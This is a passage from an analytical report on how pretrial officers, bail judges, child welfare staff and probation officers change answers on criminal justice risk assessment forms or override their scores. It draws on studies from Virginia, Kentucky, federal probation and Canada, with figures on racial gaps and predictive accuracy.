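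| Officer tries out answers | Informal | Perhaps only the final answer | Usually nobody else | Breaks a rule if the final answer is wrong |
| Officer overrides openly | Formal | Name, recommendation and reason are on file | Supervisor, state and court | Allowed within the agency's 15% |
| Officer writes a persuasive note | Formal | The text is on file but outside the override count | Court | Allowed, with no limit |

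The state's limit covers only the open override, which is the easiest of the five to review. If an officer responded to the limit by changing an answer instead, the agency's figures would improve but its records would become less accurate.

The public can see very little of this. Virginia's *Pretrial Services Act* makes pretrial reports confidential and requires courts to seal them. Defence lawyers can request the report on their own client, and are probably the most likely to notice that a job is missing from it. But judges and prosecutors can see the report before arraignment, when it circulates in court, so the defence may have little time to object.

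Riley's interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, because an officer has little to gain from telling a researcher about changing answers to see what happens. The interviews can't establish how common the practices are. The 29 Virginia officers and supervisors were volunteers, and Riley quotes only one officer on trying out answers and did not count cases. Virginia's agencies used the instrument on about 36,700 people in the year to June 2025. If officers changed a decisive answer for 1% of them, about 370 people would be affected, but the interviews provide no basis for choosing 1% over 0.1% or 5%.

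Riley concludes that her study is further evidence that risk tools are unlikely to guarantee racial equity. Her evidence supports this only in showing that officers have room to discriminate and that little of what they do is visible. Her study does not show whether officers treated people differently by race, because she did not compare how they treated similar Black and white defendants.

### Central scoring in Kentucky

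Darcy (2026) explains in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* that Kentucky took scoring away from the officers who meet defendants in 2017. Local specialists enter the police citation, interview the defendant and deal with the court, while separate risk assessment specialists complete the PSA. Four coordinators oversee the scorers for all 120 counties. Riley, who describes the scoring offices as state-run call centres, argues that this arrangement makes training and supervision easier. Scorers who never meet the defendant or face the prosecutor also have less reason to change an answer.

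A refused interview also matters less in Kentucky. The interview is voluntary, but staff must complete the criminal background check and the risk assessment either way, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services*.

Local staff still had discretion over what they told the judge. The state's Supreme Court directs them to report on the defendant's finances, past conduct, drug and alcohol history, criminal record and court attendance. Riley argues that they can persuade a judge to depart from the score by emphasising some of these facts over others. Darcy describes how staff adapt their spreadsheets for court hearings to each judge's preferences. This may be no more than good service, but it means two judges can receive different information about similar people.

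Since 2017, Kentucky has required pretrial staff to release low- and moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours if they meet the protocol's criteria. No judge decides on these releases, so an error in the score is more likely to determine the outcome.

Riley also sees drawbacks in central control. It subjects staff to closer surveillance and gives them less autonomy, and it could waste their judgement in unusual cases, where the tool's designers had little data.

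Virginia is now making a similar change. Three agencies had adopted the PSA by April 2024, and the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services expects the rest to follow by the end of 2028. The PSA has no items on employment or drug history, so officers will no longer be able to try out different answers to them. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526* (2026), approved in April, replaced officers' duty to interview defendants with a duty to conduct a risk assessment, and made interviews optional.

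The Praxis is also being replaced. The new tool recommends conditions for people whom a judge has decided to release, but does not recommend release or detention. State law still requires officers to give the court a report with recommendations. If an officer advises detention under the new system, the advice will not count as an override, because the tool will have made no recommendation on detention.

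## Judges who follow the score for some defendants and not others

Pretrial officers advise judges, who make the release decision and can depart from the tool's recommendation. The exception is automatic release by staff, which Kentucky allows for some misdemeanours. A judge can therefore release one defendant and keep another in jail even when their forms are accurate and their scores and recommendations are the same.

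### Equal recommendations, unequal decisions

Suppose 200 defendants, half white and half Black, all score 4 on the invented five-item tool, so the recommendation is release for everyone. They appear before two judges in different counties.

| Judge | White defendants | Released | Black defendants | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern county | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| Southern county | 10 | 4 | 90 | 36 |
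| Total | 100 | 76 | 100 | 44 |

Together, the judges override the recommendation for 24% of white defendants and 56% of Black defendants, even though each judge treats the two groups alike. The northern judge releases 80% of each group and the southern judge releases 40% of each. The gap arises because most of the Black defendants appear in the southern county. A single judge who saw all 200 people could produce the same totals by treating the two groups differently.

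The remedy depends on which of these is happening. Training the two judges to treat white and Black defendants alike wouldn't narrow the gap, because they already do. The gap would close only if the judges became more similar in their overall strictness. A judge who treats his defendants equally may still have a racial motive. If the southern judge is strict because most of the people he sees are Black, he may be just as strict with the few white defendants, and his record will look fair.

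### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

The most detailed evidence on unequal overrides by bail judges comes from a law that Kentucky passed in June 2011. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) reproduces the form for the state's tool, which then had 12 yes/no questions worth up to 24 points. A pending case added 7 points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. Defendants got 2 points if they had no verified local address or had lived in the area for less than a year. A score of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate and 14 or more was high. Judges saw the risk level but not the score.

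The law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Money bail is a sum a defendant must post to leave jail. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay, and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. In the months just before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges set no money bail in only 32% of them.

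In the first study of the law's effects, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found that judges used the tool much more at first, then gradually returned toward their earlier practice as official support faded. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67%. The median judge waived money bail for 37% of these defendants, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

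In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) examined whether the law helped Black and white defendants equally. High-risk defendants served as a comparison group, because the law gave judges no recommendation for them. If bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants changed more than those for high-risk defendants after June 2011, the recommendation was probably the reason. The data covered about 119,000 cases with white defendants and 23,000 with Black defendants.

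Before the law, judges waived money bail for 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between defendants with identical scores, if their scores were low enough for the recommendation to apply. Among high-risk defendants, there was no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

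Differences in risk scores explain part of the racial gap in avoiding money bail. Black defendants had an average score of 6.4, compared with 5.3 for white defendants, mainly because more of them had records of missed court dates, felony convictions or violent convictions. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so roughly two-thirds of it came from judges departing from the recommendations.

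These comparisons assume that pretrial officers filled in the form the same way for both groups. If officers were more willing to accept a white defendant's address as verified, the gap between truly comparable defendants would be larger than the one Albright measured.

A changed answer could also have substantially affected bail. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off of 14 were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Albright attributes 6 to 8 percentage points of this difference to the recommendation. The rest comes from the "moderate" label and the larger share of people with felony convictions above the cut-off.

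The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 81% of cases, so the new requirement probably explains only a small part of the change. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimated that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, down from 50%. The main text of that version has no section on race, so the racial figures come from the 2024 working paper.

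### Differences between counties

A 2019 version of Albright's research found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white ones. Outlets including The Intercept (2020) covered the research. The later analysis suggests that the main cause of this gap was not individual judges jailing Black defendants and releasing white ones with the same score.

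Albright repeated the comparison while allowing each judge to respond differently to the law, which in effect compares Black and white defendants who came before the same judge. The racial difference shrank from 8 points to about 2 and was no longer statistically significant. Comparing defendants within the same county gave similar results. Stevenson had found the same pattern for release from jail, with white defendants gaining more across the state but not within the same circuit court.

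Kentucky therefore looks more like the two invented counties than like one biased judge. Fewer than 5% of defendants are Black in over half of its counties, but more than 30% are in a handful. Albright looked at 114 judges who had made at least 50 bail decisions both before and after the law. Their average response to the recommendation was 15 points, and a judge's response was about 4 points smaller for each additional 10 percentage points in the Black share of that judge's defendants.

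It is uncertain why judges in those counties responded less. Albright suggests that they expected less political protection from the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. Albright also had data for 94 of the judges on other possible explanations, namely the judges' experience, contested elections and local crime rates, and none of these removed the relationship. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural, so the data can't clearly separate the effect of defendants' race from other differences between urban and rural counties.

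The remaining 2 points might be due to unequal treatment by individual judges or to chance. Either way, a Black defendant with a moderate score was less likely to benefit from a recommendation that was supposed to be the same across the state.

### Comparing a judge's overrides with the algorithm

Unequal overrides could still be justified if judges knew something relevant that the tool missed. To find out, a researcher has to know what would have happened if the judge had followed the tool, but court records show only part of this. If a judge detains someone whom the tool would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court.

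Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around the problem by studying a large mid-Atlantic city where defendants are assigned to judges more or less by chance, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release far more defendants than others, and the more lenient judges' cases provide evidence about people whom a stricter judge would have detained.

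Suppose 70% of a court's defendants score 4 or less. One judge releases 80% of these low-scoring defendants, and 14% of those released miss court or get arrested. A more lenient judge releases 90% of them, and 15% of those released miss court or get arrested. If the trend continues, the figure would be 16% for a judge who released them all, so 16% is the estimated rate if the court released everyone who scores 4 or less and nobody else. Another judge also releases 70% of all defendants but chooses them herself. If fewer than 16% of them miss court or get arrested, her choices are better than the tool's.

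The researchers repeated this calculation at many cut-offs to compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. A judge who jails more people will usually have fewer failures among those released, even without any skill at predicting who will fail. Holding the release rate fixed separates the accuracy of a judge's choices from how strict the judge is.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, according to the 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

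The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the tool about as often, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A limit on overrides, like Virginia's 15% for pretrial agencies, would therefore restrict them as much as their less accurate colleagues.

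The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the tool didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money. The other judges gave far more weight to demographic factors, including race, and too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also relied more on money bail, whereas the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling.

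The less accurate judges also reacted more strongly when a defendant from one of their earlier cases was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They became much more likely to detain other people with low scores, mainly those who resembled the people typically arrested for such crimes. This did not make their later decisions more accurate.

The findings held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. But they come from one city, and the method doesn't check whether the recorded score is accurate. If an officer lowers a score by leaving out a conviction, and the judge notices and detains the defendant, the case counts as an override even though an accurate form might have recommended detention. Judges also get some of their information from pretrial officers' notes, which can be slanted too.

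### Scores as protection from blame

Kentucky's judges and the less accurate judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a similar reason to be cautious. A judge's mistake is visible when someone they release commits a crime, but not when they jail someone who would have come back to court without trouble. A recommendation to release can shift some of the blame for a bad outcome away from the judge, but it helps less when the judge expects the public to be angry anyway.

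For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. He also interviewed pretrial officers, defenders and prosecutors, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Most hearings lasted about five minutes, and judges had to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions they could.

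Esthappan found that judges cited scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions. A high score can make detention or strict conditions look like a neutral calculation, while a judge who disagrees with a low score can discuss other factors instead. Judges were also more willing to defer to the score when they thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety. A wrong decision in such a case posed little risk to their reputation.

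A judge who follows the score for some defendants and not others may believe that each decision is right. But how much the score influences a decision then depends on the charge and on who might complain. The interviews are better evidence of how judges think about scores than of how often scores change their decisions. They also can't show whether judges followed the score differently for Black and white defendants with the same charge.

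Elections can also change how judges use scores. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but soon returned to their usual practice afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. High-risk defendants with the same recommendation thus had different chances of release, depending partly on the date of their hearing.

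### Leniency towards the young in Virginia

Some unequal overrides reflect a disagreement about the purpose of the decision. Virginia has a separate tool for sentencing, which recommends alternatives to prison for lower-risk people convicted of certain non-violent felonies. If judges had followed it, up to 25% more of the eligible defendants would have avoided prison, according to the American Constitution Society. Instead, the share who avoided prison fell from 34% to 33%. The median judge accepted only about 40% of the recommendations for an alternative sentence.

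Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores, but reoffending did not clearly fall. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more often.

Judged by predictive accuracy alone, this leniency is a mistake. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. The tool predicts reoffending and does not consider blame, so a judge could accept the prediction and still have a good reason not to follow the recommendation.

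That defence is weaker at a bail hearing, where judges are supposed to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. It also doesn't explain racial differences. Albright notes that Stevenson and Doleac, too, found signs that judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

### A randomised trial of the PSA

The studies in Kentucky and Virginia compare decisions before and after a policy change, so other events could have influenced the results. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomising whether the judge saw the PSA. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed nearly 1,900 first arrests from the trial.

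Seeing the PSA made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards, and it had little effect on racial differences. There was suggestive evidence that it led to milder decisions for women, whatever their risk, and stricter ones for men with high scores. An average close to zero can hide opposite changes like these.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) later used the same trial to test whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, they found that it did not improve the judge's choices about cash bail. They also estimated that replacing the judge with the PSA's recommendations would have made those choices less accurate. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

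This seems to contradict the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. The results may differ partly because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, which tests how well the tool ranks people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, including the cut-offs. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them, and a judge who overrides it can improve the results just by being more lenient. The places, judges and tools also differed, so neither result shows how well judges perform elsewhere.

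### Corrections by child welfare staff

Some of the strongest evidence in favour of overrides comes from outside the courts. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score and decide whether the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether staff would follow incorrect scores.

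Staff were less likely to act on the recommendation when the score was wrong than when it was right, even though nobody had told them which scores were wrong. They had the caller's account and the family's records, which could reveal that a score made no sense. The wrong scores came from honest errors in the inputs (the e in the formula for a recorded answer), and staff corrected some of the damage.

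Overrides in the same county also reduced a racial gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) draws on four years of decisions and interviews with the staff. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9%. The staff said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

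A smaller racial gap doesn't prove the decisions were better, because the gap would also have shrunk if staff had ignored real danger to some Black children. The researchers' results on accuracy were mixed, so the case for these overrides is stronger on equality than on prediction. Still, the overrides contradict the idea that human discretion always adds prejudice to an otherwise neutral score.

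Overrides are most likely to help when the official knows relevant facts that the form left out or got wrong, and can tell whether they are responding to those facts or to a recent scare or fear of criticism. Child welfare staff in Allegheny looked into the family's circumstances before they decided. A bail judge may have similar information but only a few minutes to read it, which may be why nobody in court caught the faulty PSA in the 2017 San Francisco gun case.

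## Probation officers who adjust scores and override risk levels

Probation officers supervise people whom a court has convicted. The same officer may interview a person, score the risk form, decide whether to override the result and then see that person every month. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County could only accept or reject a finished score, but a probation officer who disagrees with a result can also change the answers that produce it.

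### Answers that depend on an interview

Early scored tools relied mainly on facts such as age, sex and criminal history. According to the CSG Justice Center's *Risk Instruments Guide* (2020), later tools added "dynamic" factors, which can change, and needs that contribute to a person's offending. Probation services use these later tools because they must decide both how closely to supervise each person and what to work on with them.

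The best-known examples are the Level of Service tools, which originated in Canada. *Negotiated Risk* (Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull, 2009) counted more than ten versions, which officials use for men, women and young people at most stages from sentencing to release. One of the main versions, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), covers criminal history, education and employment, family, leisure, companions, alcohol and drugs, attitudes to crime, and antisocial behaviour. An officer can check convictions against a record, but there is no such record of a person's attitudes or their friends' influence.

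Tafrate, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Ten Things Risk/Needs Assessment Is Not*, give examples of how much interpretation an assessment takes. In one, a client sincerely describes a friend as a good influence, then mentions that the friend supplies him with drugs. Tafrate and colleagues think the officer should still treat the friend as a possible risk. In another, a man convicted of stealing a car says that the owner left it running and somebody was going to take it. When the officer remarks that he seems to think he had a right to the car, the man replies that he knew it was wrong. An officer who had moved on after his first answer might have recorded a worse attitude to crime without meaning to change the score.

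Tafrate and his co-authors argue that officers worry too much about clients lying, because clients' accounts of their offending mostly match official records. They advise officers to check doubtful answers with partners, employers or treatment providers. They have also heard officers call scoring an item "dinging" the client, as if each point were a punishment. An officer who sees points that way has a reason to leave out a point when in doubt.

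Interview answers don't always add much to a risk score. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which US federal probation officers use, has 15 items worth up to 18 points in total. A score of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 9 is low/moderate, 10 to 12 is moderate, and 13 or more is high. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) reports an average score of 7.5 for people whose risk levels officers did not override. Criminal history contributed 4.5 of those points, social networks 1.2, drugs and alcohol 0.5, and attitudes less than 0.2.

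Even so, one more point for a bad influence can raise a person's score from 9 to 10, which moves them from low/moderate to moderate risk. An earlier study of the same system, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016), found that officers made an average of 1.7 contacts a month about people at low/moderate risk and 2.5 about people at moderate risk. These include contacts with employers, relatives and treatment providers.

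### Officers who complete the form but don't follow it

Miller and Maloney (2013), in *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, used a national American survey to study frontline staff who had to complete a tool and base decisions on it. Most filled in the form but didn't always follow the result.

The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. About half of the staff were "substantive" compliers, who completed the form carefully and honestly and tended to use it in their decisions. The rest complied only formally, filling in the form but often making decisions that didn't match it, and in some cases manipulating the information.

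Manipulation was only one of the behaviours in the second group, and not everyone in that group reported it, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of American probation officers falsify risk scores. The finding is more worrying for agencies that measure compliance by counting completed forms, because both groups would do well by that measure.

An Australian survey with more direct questions about manipulation went to 125 probation and parole staff, and 75 replied. The resulting paper, *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools* (Schaefer and Williamson, 2018), concluded that several kinds of noncompliance were fairly common. The figures below come from a summary by Colorado Probation.

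| What staff reported | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|
| Completing assessments carelessly | About 33% |
| Minimising, exaggerating or manipulating information | 25% |
| Deciding on something more or less restrictive than the tool recommended | Over 50% |
| Frequently working on needs the tool had not identified | 78% |
| Sometimes disregarding needs the tool had identified | 44% |

The 25% represents about 19 people. Because it is a share of staff rather than forms, an officer who once softened an answer may count the same as one who does it every week. It also combines officers who made clients look safer with those who made them look more dangerous. Staff who altered answers may have been less willing to take a survey about compliance, or to admit doing so, so the true share could well be higher.

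Emotionally exhausted staff were 2.5 times more likely to use the tools improperly. Staff who felt they were accomplishing something had nearly half the odds of manipulating information. The sample was small, so these estimates are rough. Longer-serving staff also complied less. If exhaustion is a cause, some of the wrong answers are probably careless rather than deliberate.

Officers' opinion of the tool also seems to matter. Miller and Maloney found that compliance was related to training, monitoring, belief in risk tools, and whether staff thought their agency treated people fairly. In a statewide survey of juvenile probation officers, *Facilitators of Practitioner Adherence to a Risk/Need Assessment Tool* (2020) linked careful use of the youth version of the LS/CMI to officers' attitudes and, mostly indirectly, to leadership. These findings are correlations based on officers' self-reports,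 and officers who dislike a tool may be more willing to admit ignoring it.

### Scoring people leniently to offset discrimination

Some officials depart from the tool because they think it is unfair to the person they are assessing. Hannah-Moffat and her co-authors interviewed 71 criminal justice professionals in Canada and found that they used their discretion to reduce what they saw as the discriminatory effects of risk assessment. They also valued the tools because a score made their decisions easier to defend in public. The interviews show the motive but not how often anyone acted on it, or how often they did so by changing an answer rather than overriding the result.

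Some evidence supports the officials' concern. *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (2026), a study from Quebec, discusses a 2014 meta-analysis by Wilson and Gutierrez that covered over 21,000 Indigenous and 42,000 non-Indigenous people. The Level of Service Inventory predicted reoffending in both groups, but most of its subscales predicted it less well for Indigenous people.

However, a tool can predict less well for a group without scoring its members too high. It can be poor at distinguishing the riskier members from the others and still be right about the group's average risk. If officers then took a few points off every Indigenous person's score, the average would become too low and the tool would be no better at telling people apart. Lenient scoring corrects an error only if the scores overstate the group's risk.

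Even an accurate adjustment can hide a tool's bias. Suppose a tool overstates risk for one group by 3 points, so that members who score 20 reoffend as often as other people who score 17. Officers who notice this record a 17 for those members, who then get the right amount of supervision. When researchers later check the tool, they find that people with a recorded 17 reoffend equally often in both groups, and they report no bias. The designers leave the tool as it is, and members of the group whose officers follow the manual still get a 20.

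Leaving out points can also keep the person from getting help, because the same form guides the treatment plan. If an officer leaves a drug problem off the form to keep the score down, the plan may not include drug treatment.

Discretion can also make discrimination worse. Hannah-Moffat and her co-authors cite research by Hudson and Bramhall (2005) on how probation officers assessed Asian people as evidence that ethnicity can influence which risk factors officers see. Different officers can use the same vague item about attitudes to correct for prejudice or to express it.

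### How federal officers override the PCRA

Overrides are easier to count than changes to answers because they leave a record. One of the largest studies of overrides, by Cohen and colleagues (2020), covers 259,571 people across all 94 federal districts who had their first PCRA between August 2012 and July 2017.

Federal policy allowed two kinds of override. Officers could make a policy override for people with sexual offence convictions, persistent violence, severe mental illness, or an extensive criminal history at a young age. They could make a discretionary override for any other reason, but had to justify it in writing. Both kinds needed a supervisor's approval and were meant to be relatively rare.

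Officers overrode the result for 27,480 people, or 10.6%. About 99% of these overrides raised the risk level. About 22,000 people had reached the highest level through their scores, and officers moved another 17,001 into it, so more than four in ten of the people at that level were there because of an override.

Officers' written reasons for discretionary overrides suggest that many thought the PCRA gave too little weight to factors it already counted. Substance abuse was the most common reason, at 25%, followed by mental health at 14% and noncompliance and violence at 12% each. According to Cohen and his co-authors, over half of the reasons concerned factors the PCRA had already scored. They call this double-counting because a drug problem, for example, raises the score and is then used to justify an override that raises the risk level.

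Some overrides had little to do with risk. Officers cited electronic monitoring or the collection of fines, which take up staff time whether or not the person is dangerous. An officer may have been right that the person needed more contact, but recording that need as a higher risk level makes the data misleading.

### What the overrides did to prediction

Cohen and his co-authors measured accuracy with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one person at random who had a new arrest and one who didn't. The AUC is the chance that the first person had the higher risk level, with a tie counting as half:

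AUC = P(L₁ > L₀) + ½P(L₁ = L₀)

L₁ is the risk level of the person with the new arrest, and L₀ is the other person's. An AUC of 1 means the levels always put the two in the right order, and 0.5 means they do no better than a coin toss. The outcome was any new arrest within 24 months, not counting technical breaches of supervision.

| Override | People | Moved to the highest level | AUC of original levels | AUC after override |
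|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual offence policy | 12,321 | 93% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 70% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 31% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 62% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The fall from 0.67 to 0.56 comes mostly from the sexual offence policy and is weak evidence about officers' judgement. Federal policy recommended starting sexual offence cases at the highest level while officers investigated, then lowering the level for people who turned out not to need it. When nearly everyone has the same level, nearly every comparison is a tie, and the AUC has to be close to 0.5. Officers could therefore follow the policy perfectly and still produce an AUC of 0.51 on the first assessment.

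The policy rested on the doubtful belief that a general tool like the PCRA might not work for people with sexual offence convictions. Later federal research found that the tool predicts their general and violent reoffending, and that many of them have fewer new arrests than other people under supervision. The courts have since changed the policy, and officers now wait for the background investigation before they assign a risk level.

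Discretionary overrides are a better test of officers' judgement, and the fall was much smaller for them. But the AUC isn't an ideal way to judge these overrides. Suppose officers were right that some people were riskier than their scores indicated, and moved them all up one level. Those people would stay in the same order, so the AUC among them would barely change even though the officers were right. It is more useful to compare people whose levels were overridden with people who had the same scores but no override.

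The researchers matched the two groups on their PCRA scores, age, race, sex and district. The last column below shows estimates calculated from their regression coefficients.

| Original level | New arrest, with discretionary override | New arrest, matched people without one |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | About 7% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | About 17% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | About 27% |

Judging by these figures, officers seem to have picked out people who were slightly riskier than their scores suggested, although according to the study's subtitle, overrides shuffled people "without any improvements in prediction". But officers raised their risk levels much too far. Moving someone from low/moderate to moderate implies a risk of about 27%, when the actual figure was about 21%. Most low-risk people with discretionary overrides moved up to low/moderate, which implies a risk of about 17%, more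 than twice their actual rate.

Cohen and his co-authors also report that people with overrides had about 60% lower odds of a new arrest than matched people at the same final risk level without overrides. Because the final levels were the same, the difference mainly reflects how far above people's actual risk the officers had set their levels. It doesn't show that the officers chose unusually safe people to override.

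### Could closer supervision explain the result?

An officer could reply that the people were as dangerous as the officer thought, and that the overrides worked because closer supervision kept them from being arrested.

The 2020 paper responds that the overall rate of new arrests was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both figures count the same people and the same arrests, so they would be identical no matter how many crimes supervision had prevented.

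The 2016 study by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten is a better test because it recorded how closely officers supervised people. It covers 58,524 people assessed between August 2012 and December 2013. The later study also covers that period, so the two aren't independent.

| Original level | Level after override | People | Contacts a month | New arrest within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unchanged | 17,881 | 1.1 | 4.0% |
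| Low | High | 1,272 | 3.1 | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | Unchanged | 21,593 | 1.7 | 10.9% |
| Low/moderate | High | 1,157 | 3.3 | 10.8% |
| Moderate | Unchanged | 10,197 | 2.5 | 21.0% |
| Moderate | High | 907 | 3.7 | 21.0% |
| High | Unchanged | 3,350 | 3.3 | 32.0% |

Officers supervised people according to the new level and arranged more treatment for them. Among low-risk people, 55% of those with an override received treatment paid for by the probation office, compared with 10% of the others. But people were rearrested at close to the rate for their original level. This was also true of violent arrests, where the rate for low-risk people was 0.6% whether officers kept them at that level or moved them to the highest one.

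The officers' reply is right only if closer supervision reduced new arrests from 32% to 4% among the low-risk people, to 11% in the next group, and to 21% in the third. Each of these rates is almost exactly what the original score predicted, so it is much more likely that the original score was about right.

Closer supervision could still have had a small benefit. The low-risk people whom officers moved to the highest level might have had a real risk of 5%, which supervision lowered to 4.2%. A sample of 1,272 people is too small to rule out that difference. More contact could also have led officers to discover more offences, which would hide some of the benefit, or to send people back to prison for technical breaches, which would prevent new arrests without making anyone less likely to offend in the community. Only random assignment to closer supervision could separate these effects.

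Whatever its benefit, the extra supervision took a lot of staff time. The 1,272 low-risk people supervised at the highest level each received about two extra contacts a month, or roughly 2,500 a month in total. Officers could have spent that time on people with a 32% chance of a new arrest.

### Overrides by race

Black people received fewer federal overrides, which may be surprising because almost every override raised the risk level. The rates below are calculated from the group shares that Cohen and colleagues published in 2020.

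| Group | Any override | Sexual offence policy | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 16.3% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Black | 7.6% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Hispanic, any race | 6.2% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Other | 12.1% | 6.9% | 4.2% |

Most of the gap between white and Black people comes from the sexual offence policy. The policy may also explain some of the remaining gap, because officers sometimes recorded policy reasons as discretionary ones. In the 2016 study, the researchers read the written reasons and moved 45% of the discretionary overrides into the policy categories. After that, the discretionary override rate was 3.1% for white people and 2.8% for Black people.

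These rates don't show whether officers treated comparable people alike. Officers overrode the risk levels of low-risk people more often than those of others, and they couldn't raise anyone already at the highest level. A group with higher average scores would therefore get fewer upward overrides even if officers ignored race. To test whether race affected overrides, a researcher would have to compare people of different races with the same score, the same offence and preferably the same officer. The matched analysis doesn't do this, because it compares people with overrides to people of the same race without them.

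It is also unclear which group the overrides disadvantaged. A white person whose risk level is needlessly raised has more appointments and more chances to be caught breaking a rule, but is also more likely to get treatment. If officers had scored white people leniently, some upward overrides would only have restored the level an accurate form would have given. The study took the recorded scores as given, so it can't test this.

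### Overrides in Canada

Canadian researchers have mostly found the same pattern with the Level of Service tools. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, analysed the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode the tool's risk level for 15.4% of them, and 94.1% of the overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Officers' use of overrides varied with the person's gender, race and type of offence.

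Cohen and his co-authors summarise several other studies from Canada. In a 2012 study by Wormith and colleagues, officers overrode the LS/CMI for 35% of people convicted of sexual offences and 15% of other people. Among young people, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found override rates of 74% for sexual offences and 42% for others, and every override raised the risk level. Overrides reduced accuracy in both studies. Wormith and colleagues (2015) found that overrides weakened the prediction of general and violent reoffending for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people.

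A 2018 study by Guay and Parent is an exception, because officers lowered the risk level more often (144 people) than they raised it (93). They overrode only 6.5% of 3,646 cases. Predictive accuracy, measured by AUC, still fell among the people with overrides. Caution may explain why most officers raise levels, but removing that tendency would not necessarily make their overrides accurate. In Ohio, where officers overrode 7% of juvenile assessments, accuracy also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

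Officers seem particularly likely to override the result when the offence is alarming. Hazel Kemshall's review, which Russell Webster summarises on his blog, lists overreaction to vivid and catastrophic risks among the common sources of bias in probation. Fear of blame, which influenced pretrial officers in Virginia, would also encourage such overrides.

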